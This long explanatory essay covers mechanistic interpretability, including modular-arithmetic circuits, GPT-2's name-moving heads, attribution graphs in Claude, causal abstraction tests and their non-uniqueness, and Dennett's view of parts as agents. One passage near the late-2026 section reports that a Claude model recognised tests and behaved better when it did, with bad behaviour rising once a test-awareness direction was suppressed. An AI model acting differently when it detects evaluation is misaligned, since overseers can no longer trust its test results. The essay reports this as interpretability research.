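The highest-scoring wrong answers are now 4 and 12, which each score 1, so the right answer's lead has grown from 0.13 to 1. The real network uses five hands, which go round 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times in 113 hours.

The trigonometric rules require the network to multiply one input by another, but its units only multiply inputs by fixed weights. Part of the multiplying happens in *attention heads*, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. A head gives each earlier position a share and adds up the information from those positions in proportion to their shares. Since the shares also depend on the inputs, the result contains products of inputs. The units do the rest by replacing any negative total with zero. This bends their response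 in a way that works a little like squaring, and (*x* + *y*)² contains the product 2*xy*.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account in several ways. Of the 512 units in the network's main layer, 433 respond almost entirely to one of the five hands. The network produces 1,442,897 scores, one for each answer to each question, and the formula above accounts for 95% of their variation with one adjustable strength for each hand. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a dot-by-dot copy, and this pattern easily meets that standard.

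The other 5% seems to be mostly the network's own error. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the average error on unseen pairs fell to about a fifth. Removing any one of the five hands from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five hands made it better. The account still fits 79 units less well.

The researchers could also see when the network began to calculate. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it still did badly on new pairs, so the usual test would have indicated only memorisation. But over this period, removing the five hands damaged its answers to the training pairs more and more, which showed that it was already shifting from memory to calculation. Its accuracy on new pairs jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers.

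This network, like the circuit of gates that picks the larger of two numbers, leaves nothing for a homunculus to do. But nobody designed the network the way engineers designed those gates. A programmer dividing the task from above would probably have one part add the numbers and another subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network has no such parts, so someone using Dennett's top-down method would have identified the overall task correctly but got the intermediate steps wrong.

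### What differently trained networks share

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric rules in an image generator that had learned to add numbers given as pictures.

Networks also learn modular multiplication, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network turns this multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms. Researchers had previously looked for repeating patterns in the numbers themselves rather than in their logarithms. They found nearly every possible frequency at once, which suggested an algorithm that was much harder to interpret.

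We can multiply on a 7-hour clock by adding exponents, because every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their exponents, 2 and 4, and get 6. The powers repeat after six steps, so an exponent of 6 is the same as 0, and the answer is 3⁰, or 1. (The ordinary product is 8, which is 1 on a 7-hour clock.) When researchers look in the network for hands that turn steadily as the *exponent* increases, they find only a few. The network's parts had looked messy only because they were described in terms that suit addition. Neuroscientists who can't find a brain region for a function on their list might also be using unsuitable terms.

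Networks that learn modular addition can differ in detail. Changing the training settings produced what looked like two different circuits, nicknamed the "clock" and the "pizza", and some networks encode numbers with far more frequencies than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, these networks all use the same algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

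Each group of units only narrows down the answer. On a 12-hour clock, suppose one group narrows 9 + 5 down to 2, 5, 8 or 11, and another narrows it down to 2, 6 or 10. Only 2 is on both lists. These lists are exact because 3 and 4 divide 12. The network adds modulo 113, which is prime, so its lists can only be approximate, and it needs enough of them to single out one answer. Whether two such networks have the same decomposition therefore depends on how much detail we include.

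### Job titles inside GPT-2

Mathematicians can completely define the task of adding on a clock. Two months before Nanda's team published, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had tried to explain a behaviour that a language model had learned from ordinary text. The model was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model got 79.7% of such sentences right in one run.

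Wang and colleagues found a *circuit* for this task, a set of connected components that together perform it. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes named for their functions. "Duplicate token" heads detect that John has already appeared. "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name into the prediction. This closely resembles the flow chart of homunculi that Dennett described in the 1970s, so we can ask whether arithmetic has replaced the functional description of each class.

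A head's arithmetic consists mainly of four tables of weights, or matrices. Two of them produce a score for how well the current position matches each earlier word, and the head converts the scores into shares of attention:

share for a word = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

The other two matrices determine what the head adds to the model's running calculation when it attends to a word.

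The behaviour of a duplicate-token head is easy to trace to arithmetic. Its first two matrices give a high score when the two words being compared are the same. The head computes this score by multiplying two lists of numbers together and adding up the results, so no part of it has to recognise a name such as John.

A name mover head copies a name and chooses which one to copy. The second pair of matrices does the copying. When Wang and colleagues applied these matrices to a name directly, without the rest of the sentence, the same name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The choice of name depends on the attention scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mary and both occurrences of John start with a score of 2. Ignoring the other words, each gets a third of the attention, so John gets two thirds in total.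 If the S-inhibition heads "inhibit" John by subtracting 3 from the score of each occurrence, Mary's share rises to e² / (e² + 2e⁻¹), or 91%.

But we still need to explain why the S-inhibition heads lower the score for John and not for Mary. The evidence for most of the circuit comes from *causal intervention*, which means changing what one component passes on and seeing what happens to the others. This shows that a head has the effect its name describes, but it doesn't by itself show how the numbers in the head's matrices produce that effect. The behaviour of the S-inhibition heads has therefore been only partly traced to arithmetic.

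The "backup name movers" are even harder to explain. These heads do little copying until someone switches off the ordinary name movers, and then they take over. Each head applies the same matrices to whatever numbers reach it and does not monitor the others. For now, the name "backup" describes what these heads do without explaining it, because the circuit doesn't show why the altered numbers make these particular heads start copying.

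Wang and colleagues checked whether the circuit on its own performs about as well as the whole model, whether it leaves out anything important, and whether it includes anything unnecessary. The results supported their explanation but also revealed gaps. These checks can't show whether the heads' labels describe their general function, because the researchers chose the labels after studying one kind of sentence. A head that moves names in those sentences may do a more general job that includes moving names, like the transistor that seemed necessary only for *Donkey Kong*.

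### How a model plans a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied these methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Many of the model's units respond to several things that seem unrelated, so the researchers trained a second set of components, called *features*, to imitate those units. The 30 million features are patterns of activity, often spread over many of the original units, that stand for things as specific as a word or as general as a mood.

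For a given prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph*, which shows the active features and how strongly each one raises or lowers the others. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. A shortcut also runs directly from Dallas to Austin. The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers test it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

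In one graph, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected that Claude, which produces one word at a time, would improvise and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

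The researchers then changed those features to test their effect on the poem. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break made "habit" the likely ending. It also changed the middle of the line, because "like a starving" did not fit before "habit". The researchers could also insert a word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude had written a line ending in "night". With a feature for "green" switched on at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the "rabbit" poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

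We could describe this by saying that Claude wants to end on "rabbit" and chooses its words accordingly. Unlike the improvisation theory, this description correctly predicts that changing the intended ending will change words well before it. The graph also replaces part of the description with a mechanism. The "rabbit" features raise the activity of features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable, and no further planner has to look at the plan.

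The replacement is incomplete, though. Attribution graphs take as given how attention heads distribute their attention, yet heads have to carry the information from the line break to the words that depend on it. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They don't know whether Claude writes the others without a plan or their tools failed to detect one.

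### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, it describes adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school, but Lindsey and colleagues found a different method in the attribution graph.

One path through the model estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. A second path works out the last digit. A feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, without any step that carries a 1.

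When the question included the follow-up, the graph showed the same features computing the sum, so Claude had not switched to the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to add and to explain addition separately, the second by imitating explanations in its training data. Someone decomposing a mind from above who accepted Claude's explanation would look for a component that carries digits, and there isn't one. People's accounts of how they think could mislead psychologists in the same way.

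The last-digit feature's label also still fits in new tasks, including some that don't look like sums, unlike the label for the *Donkey Kong* transistor. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume came out around 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 to 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. "Adds a 6 to a 9" therefore describes the feature much better than "helps with arithmetic questions".

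### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Part of what is missing appears in the graphs as *error nodes*, which the researchers add because the features don't reproduce the original model's activity exactly. These nodes make up the difference, so the totals come out right, but nobody can say what an error node stands for. If an important step runs through one, the graph shows that something happened there but not what it was.

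Other steps are missing from the graph. When Claude gives the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it uses many of the same features for each language, but a crucial part of the computation changes where the attention heads attend. The graph can't show this because it holds attention fixed. Lindsey and colleagues call the case a kind of counterexample to their own method.

The interventions don't always provide independent evidence either. The researchers hold the changed features in place up to a chosen layer, so anything before that layer is bound to agree with the graph's direct effects. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" and the meadow's "verdant green", because these aren't bound to agree with the graph.

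### The state of the field in late 2026

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It would instead work on specific safety problems and judge its methods by whether they helped. The team included people who had produced some of the best decompositions. Neel Nanda is the post's first author, and his co-authors include Arthur Conmy, who worked on the GPT-2 circuit, and Callum McDougall, who worked on the study of Claude.

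The team gave several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach". Methods that break activity down into features leave a significant error, which shows no sign of going away. When one part of a model is switched off, others compensate, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2, so switching it off doesn't show what it contributed. And a model that works for hours, calling on other programs and reading their results, does far more than a single graph can cover. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the tools that separate activity into features, and concluded that they were good for finding things nobody had thought of but often no better than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for. It did not rule out that near-complete reverse-engineering would work with more time.

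Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, and that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what it does write reveals less. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

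At about the same time, other researchers became more hopeful about decomposition and questioned whether the original units (which they call neurons) were as muddled as people thought. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had rated the units of a small language model for how easy they were to interpret, with a median score of 0 out of 14. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now estimates that about 90% of the units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if we count a unit's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. He calls the figures preliminary, and they depend on what counts as one job. His explanation is that a unit's job branches out as it learns. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless we know the history.

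Two more studies from November 2026 support the same conclusion. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that individual units are usually inactive, and that a short description can capture what each one does and help predict when it will respond. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a unit adds to the output rather than what activates it. One unit makes "John" more likely in response to two otherwise unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

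If these results hold up, researchers may know the job of nearly every unit in a large model. That would be a huge advance on 2023, but they would still have to explain the connections between units. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, with each weight showing how one part affects another. But many parts have to communicate through far fewer shared channels, so some end up connected by accident. Two features that are never active together can still have a strong connection that does nothing useful, and someone reading the weights would mistake it for part of the design. Turner and colleagues studied this problem in a model with a single layer, while commercial models have many.

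Another approach starts higher up, by reading off the concepts a model is using partway through its calculation. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* estimates how small changes in activity at an intermediate layer affect the model's later output, on average across many texts, and uses this to translate the activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary version that discards the noisiest data and more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning. A lens like this could help fill in the middle levels, because an intermediate result such as "Texas" is much closer to a belief than a weight is. But it lists what is present at each stage without explaining how one stage produces the next.

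Researchers can sometimes skip the middle levels. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the model's rate of bad behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, this was because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction. The rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%. In everyday terms, they had weakened the model's belief that it was being tested, and its behaviour changed as that description would lead us to expect. They did this without knowing how the model recognised tests or how recognising them led it to behave better.

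## Does a neural network have one correct decomposition?

Two research teams could decompose the same network and reach different explanations, each of which passes every test its team ran. One team may be wrong. But the network might also lack a single correct decomposition, much as Dennett thought a person might lack a single correct set of beliefs. To choose between these conclusions, we need to know how much the tests can rule out.

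### Swapping one sum for another

The usual test relies on *causal abstraction*, a formal relation that holds when interventions on a network have the effects a simpler model predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives a version in which the simpler model adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separate, and then adds it to the sum.

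Suppose the network's middle layer has two units, and we suspect that one holds the sum of the first two numbers and the other holds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network outputs 6. Given 4, 5 and 6, it outputs 15, and the first unit should hold 9. We run the network on 1, 2 and 3 again, but set the first unit to the value it had for 4, 5 and 6. If our guess is right, the output will be 9 + 3, or 12.

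A single successful swap is weak evidence of what a unit holds, because units in a real network aren't labeled. If the first unit held the sum of the *last* two numbers and the other unit held the first number, the swap would replace 5 with 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the replacement value from the inputs 10, 0 and 0 distinguishes the two hypotheses. The output should be 13 if the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers and 1 if it holds the sum of the last two. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report how often the network's output matches the simpler model's, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

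Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general definition. It needs two translations. One, τ, turns states of the network into values of the simpler model's variables. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. The simpler model is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention *i*,

τ(the network's state after *i*) = the simpler model's state after ω(*i*)

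If we change the network, run it and translate the result, we must get the same answer as when we translate the change and run the simpler model with it.

Networks often spread a variable over several units. Suppose the middle units hold *h*₁ = *x* + *y* + 3*z* and *h*₂ = *x* + *y* − *z*, and the output is half their total. Neither unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, but (*h*₁ + 3*h*₂)/4 equals that sum and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/4 equals the third number. We can translate the units' values into these two quantities, swap the sum, and translate back:

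| Input | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum of first two | Third number | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 27 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 with the sum from 4, 5, 6 | 18 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Researchers call this kind of translation an *alignment map*. In a large network they can't work it out by hand, so they use *distributed alignment search*, in which a computer adjusts the map until the swaps give the predicted outputs. Because the search is designed to find a map that passes this test, passing is weaker evidence when the search can try more maps.

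Even a very simple map can mislead. Suppose a network's middle units hold the three numbers separately and its output unit adds them all at once. The network never adds the first two numbers on their own, but we can translate the first two units into their sum and difference. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 3 and the difference is −1. If we change the sum to 9 and keep the difference, the units become 4 and 5, and the output is 12. Every other swap works too, so the network passes the test for adding the first two numbers first. It also passes the test for adding the last two first. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states more generally that agreement under intervention does not show where each variable is in the network.

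Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried the addition test on GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to the fourth of its twelve layers, they could find each number separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes each number using earlier numbers but not later ones. But no partial sum fitted every swap. The researchers concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several simple models, each for the inputs it fits.

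The hypothesis that the network had already added all three numbers passed that study's test perfectly at every layer, although it was true only of the late layers. The test can't distinguish the late layers from the early ones because swapping the total means swapping everything the output depends on, so the network gives the other input's answer in both cases. Pîslar and colleagues treat this hypothesis as trivial.

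### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network can pass the tests used to judge them. They trained a network with two middle layers of three units each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which of them the network uses.

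The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every combination of its units and connections in isolation. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign a logic gate to each unit in a circuit. On average, 535.8 assignments were consistent with a circuit's activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where the algorithms' intermediate steps passed every swap. They found 159 such places, with matches for both algorithms.

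Other networks also had many explanations. As the researchers widened the middle layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one explanation by the circuit method, and fewer than 2% did by the algorithm method.

Some of these explanations barely differ. If a circuit still works after we add a harmless connection to it, the search counts the result as another circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random noise the researchers added, so there are few cases that could tell the explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but there was no clear further drop after four gates.

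They also looked for the problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. The researchers could not search the earlier layers, but any circuit that works there could continue into any of the 3,209. So the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209 of them.

A later result from language models is more encouraging. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) gave models from three families questions in ordinary language and tested every subset of the groups of units that a researcher would normally report as the explanation. Alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, but less common when it was high. This suggests that the problem found in tiny networks also occurs in real ones, but not equally for every behaviour.

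### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues limited their search to groups of units and simple readings of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we allow any reversible alignment map, however complicated. They proved that causal abstraction then matches any network to any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

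1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs always put each layer into different states, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

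Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for most networks people study, though they note that the second and third can fail. Roughly, the theorem holds because the whole input can be recovered from a layer's state, so a complicated enough map can compute what the algorithm would do with that input. Each output is produced by some state of the layer, so the map can then put the network into a state that gives the algorithm's answer. The map in effect carries out the algorithm, and the network only converts the resulting state into an output.

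The theorem doesn't cover untrained networks, because they don't solve the task, but the experiments do. The researchers tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. Their algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible map, swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models whose weights were still random. The method could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, even though they never learn the task.

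The theorem resembles Searle's argument that his wall was running WordStar. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the theorem as an even stronger version of such "triviality" arguments. Block's reply about inputs the wall never received doesn't work here, because the maps also give the right outputs under intervention.

### Are simple maps enough?

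The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. Most researchers use *linear* maps, which can only multiply units' values by fixed numbers and add the results, as in the table above. The argument for them is that later parts of a network can easily read information stored this way. Linear maps also gave more believable results in the Pythia experiments. In a model that began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly from the start, while the linear map improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to trust the linear map for this reason, but admitted they could not justify this preference formally.

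But some networks store information in ways a linear map can't separate. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, which encode each symbol in the direction of their activity and the symbol's position in the size of that activity. Researchers who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that these networks had not stored the sequence.

Linear maps can also find things that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that produces grammatical English. The model is given an extra unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but the unit's output is connected to nothing, so it can't affect the rest of the model. A linear map can still tie the unit to a direction in the model's activity that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.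 Swapping the gender signal through this map then changes "is" to "are", as if the model's grammar gave "the woman" a plural verb.

The researchers found such a false link in a real Pythia model without adding a unit. They then tested a more plausible claim, that Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, carries the 1 when it adds two-digit numbers. Adding 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping in "no carry" from the second sum should lower the first answer from 91 to 81. The standard maps, which only rotate the model's activity, had not revealed a carry signal, but with a slightly more flexible linear map the researchers found one that gave the predicted answers.

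*Parasite Features* then tested whether Llama needs that signal. Removing the two dimensions of activity the map had used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The direction that registered whether a sum needed a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. In a genuine case, in which a noun's number controls its verb's number, the two corresponding directions lined up. The map could also use the same signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, although a carry should change an answer only by ten.

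A false explanation passed the swap test, and a different intervention exposed it. That second test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can make up for what researchers remove, and Llama may have a carry signal in a form that linear maps miss. But anyone who relied on the successful swaps would have reported a step that the model almost certainly doesn't take at that point.

### What else could choose between explanations?

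Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map connects it to, because the map lets us control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that all such algorithms explain much. We want an explanation to help us predict what the network will do in new cases, and a map built for the cases we have tried may be useless there.

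They compare this with a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, for instance whether the shapes match and whether the faces match. A child who really compares the pairs this way, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should also succeed with arrows. If the child fails, we were wrong about what the child had learned. The Pythia maps failed a similar test. They worked on new sentences, but not on sentences with names absent from the maps' training data.

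*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, points out the same weakness. Two systems can behave identically on one set of inputs and differ on a larger set, so an explanation that is right for the smaller set can fail on the larger one. Testing new inputs can therefore eliminate explanations, but it can't guarantee that only one remains. In the network that adds three numbers all at once, the explanations "adds the first two first" and "adds the last two first" both pass no matter how many new numbers we try.

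Choosing the simplest explanation is only of limited help. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit than its rival, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. The algorithm and the map can also each be more or less simple, and nobody has a principled way to weigh one against the other. A better reason to care about simplicity, given by Geiger and colleagues, is that training often favours compact methods that work on new inputs. For example, the network that adds on a 113-hour clock replaced its memorised answers with trigonometry. On this view, simplicity is a clue to what training produces, and researchers can test whether the clue is reliable.

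Several papers look for conditions under which researchers can claim more. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm recovers a causal abstraction of a system without anyone first proposing one, provided the system meets certain conditions, one of which suits systems in which many small parts do similar jobs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient, and proposes replacing its yes-or-no result with a measure of how close two interpretations are. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions that single out their explanation. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary, one such assumption is that the chosen heads include every route by which the names affect the answer.

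Or we could accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe motion with different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of two equally good explanations is right. But someone who wants to know whether more training would change the network's behavior can't accept both explanations if they imply different answers.

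### Dennett's two interpreters

Dennett thought that if two interpreters disagreed about what a woman really believed, no deeper fact would settle which of them was right. In *Intuition Pumps* (2013), he illustrated this with a tiny crossword that has two complete solutions, each fitting the clues about equally well. Bigger crosswords with two solutions are much harder to make, because every word has to fit with more of the others.

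Méloux and colleagues' results fit this comparison well. A network that computes one logic gate is like a puzzle with very few clues. Training it on more gates adds clues, and the number of solutions falls. The number rises when the network gets more units but no new tasks, because that adds blank squares without adding clues. A language model has far more squares than any of these networks but also vastly more clues, so we can't infer from the small cases how many solutions to expect.

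The comparison also holds when no explanation is perfect. Suppose a network compares two pairs of pictures and is right except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. We can say that it checks whether each pair matches and makes one mistake, or we can build the exception into the rule and say that it makes none. Geiger and colleagues note that the second description is more accurate, but only the first lets us say that the network *misrepresented* the pair. We make the same choice when we predict someone's behavior by attributing a false belief to them instead of inventing a strange rule that they follow perfectly. How much error to accept for a simpler description depends partly on what we want the description for.

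But Dennett's reason for saying that nothing further could settle the case of the woman doesn't apply to decompositions. He held that people with entirely different inner programs can share the same beliefs, so looking inside her head would not show which interpreter was right. A decomposition, however, is a claim about the program itself, so what we find inside is direct evidence for or against it.

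Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and change every variable in a neural network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with brains, economies or the weather. Dennett's two interpreters can only wait to see what the woman does next, but researchers who disagreed about whether Llama carries the 1 could remove the supposed carry signal and count the mistakes.

Even when we know every weight in a network, we can't always choose between two explanations of how it works. For the network that adds three numbers all at once, swaps can't settle whether it adds the first two or the last two first. The wiring shows that neither sum exists before the output, so both explanations are false if they describe the order of the steps. If they describe only what happens when we intervene, both are true, and they don't conflict.

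## Are any parts of an AI system agents themselves?

We can find the right decomposition of a network without knowing whether its parts are agents. Dennett called neurons agents because he thought their supplies depend on how well they do their jobs, whereas a computer runs all its parts regardless. We can apply the same test to the units of a neural network, processes that arise inside it during training, and language models that work in teams. This test sometimes gives a different answer from the other one used so far, which is whether we need an intentional description to predict what a part will do.

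### One error for every weight

The procedure that shifts a network's weights during training is usually *gradient descent*:

Δ*w* = −η × (slope of the overall error with respect to *w*)

Suppose a unit sends the number 3 through a weight of 0.5, and the network outputs 1.5 when it should output 2. If the error is half the squared difference, its slope with respect to the weight is (1.5 − 2) × 3, or −1.5. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.65 and the output to 1.95. Weights in earlier layers change in response to the same error, and no unit has an error of its own to reduce.

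*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) compares learning from one overall objective to a command economy, where a central authority decides who produces what and who gets credit. A unit that contributes nothing still gets its share of electricity and processor time. Engineers sometimes delete such units to save computing, but no unit adjusts its behaviour to avoid deletion, so ordinary units fail Dennett's test.

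### Units that seek excitation

Researchers have also designed units with interests of their own. In the US Air Force report *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) started from the observation that brains and societies both learn from experience and can recover after losing many members. He reasoned that if neurons are to brains as people are to societies, and people pursue happiness, as Aristotle thought, then perhaps neurons are hedonists. He admitted that the argument was not rigorous, and he relied more on experiments that the idea seemed to explain.

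Klopf also put the idea in physical terms, treating excitation as a neuron's pleasure and inhibition as its pain. If more excitation arrives within about a second after a neuron fires, the neuron strengthens the excitatory synapses that made it fire. If inhibition arrives, it strengthens the inhibitory synapses that were active when it fired. This rule lets us predict the neuron's behavior without mentioning pleasure. In a later summary, quoted in *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983), Klopf adds that neurons seek excitation only within limits that normally prevent epilepsy.

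In 1985 the computer scientist Andrew Barto described networks of "self-interested" elements. *Democratic Reinforcement* explains that these elements learn only from a feedback signal sent to all of them at once. Like Seung's synapses, they have nothing to compete for. The shared signal also gives each element little information about whether it helped. If 10,000 elements each randomly add 1 to the reward or subtract 1 from it, the total typically varies by about 100, which hides the effect of any one element.

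*Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) reports that this makes the method impractical for deep networks. Its alternative rewards each hidden unit for strengthening its outgoing weights. Those weights grow when the unit's signals help later units earn their rewards, so useful units gain influence. This resembles the economy of influence that Dennett imagined for neurons, except that a unit with no influence still gets everything it needs to run.

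### Buying and selling the right to act

Chang and colleagues built a fuller economy that resembles Holland's bucket brigade but uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the bucket brigade, a winning rule pays its own bid, so it gains by bidding as little as possible.

Suppose that winning is worth 8 to a component. Bidding 10 instead of 8 changes the result only when its best rival bids between 8 and 10, and then it wins at a loss. Bidding 6 instead of 8 changes the result only when the rival bids between 6 and 8, and then it misses a profit. So it does best by bidding 8.

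Each component can make one kind of change to the current situation. The winner makes its change and "sells" the new situation to whichever component wins the next auction:

profit = reward + γ × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this one)

Here γ makes later income count for less. If food is worth 10, a component that eats it should bid 10 for the chance. With γ = 1, a component that brings the animal to the food would receive 10 from the eater, so it should bid 10 as well. A component that turns the animal the wrong way produces a situation worth nothing to the others.

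The seller receives the highest bid but the buyer pays only the second-highest, so the two amounts can differ. If the eater's best rival bids 0, the eater can bid 1,000 and pay nothing, but the component before it will then value its own job at 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They prevent it by including at least two copies of every component, which should bid the same amount, so that the top two bids match.

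They proved that if every component bids the true long-term value of its action, none can gain by changing its bid, and the system as a whole takes the best actions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the components will learn to bid this way. If winning is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, bids of 100 and 0 are also stable, because the first component wins for free and the second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2.

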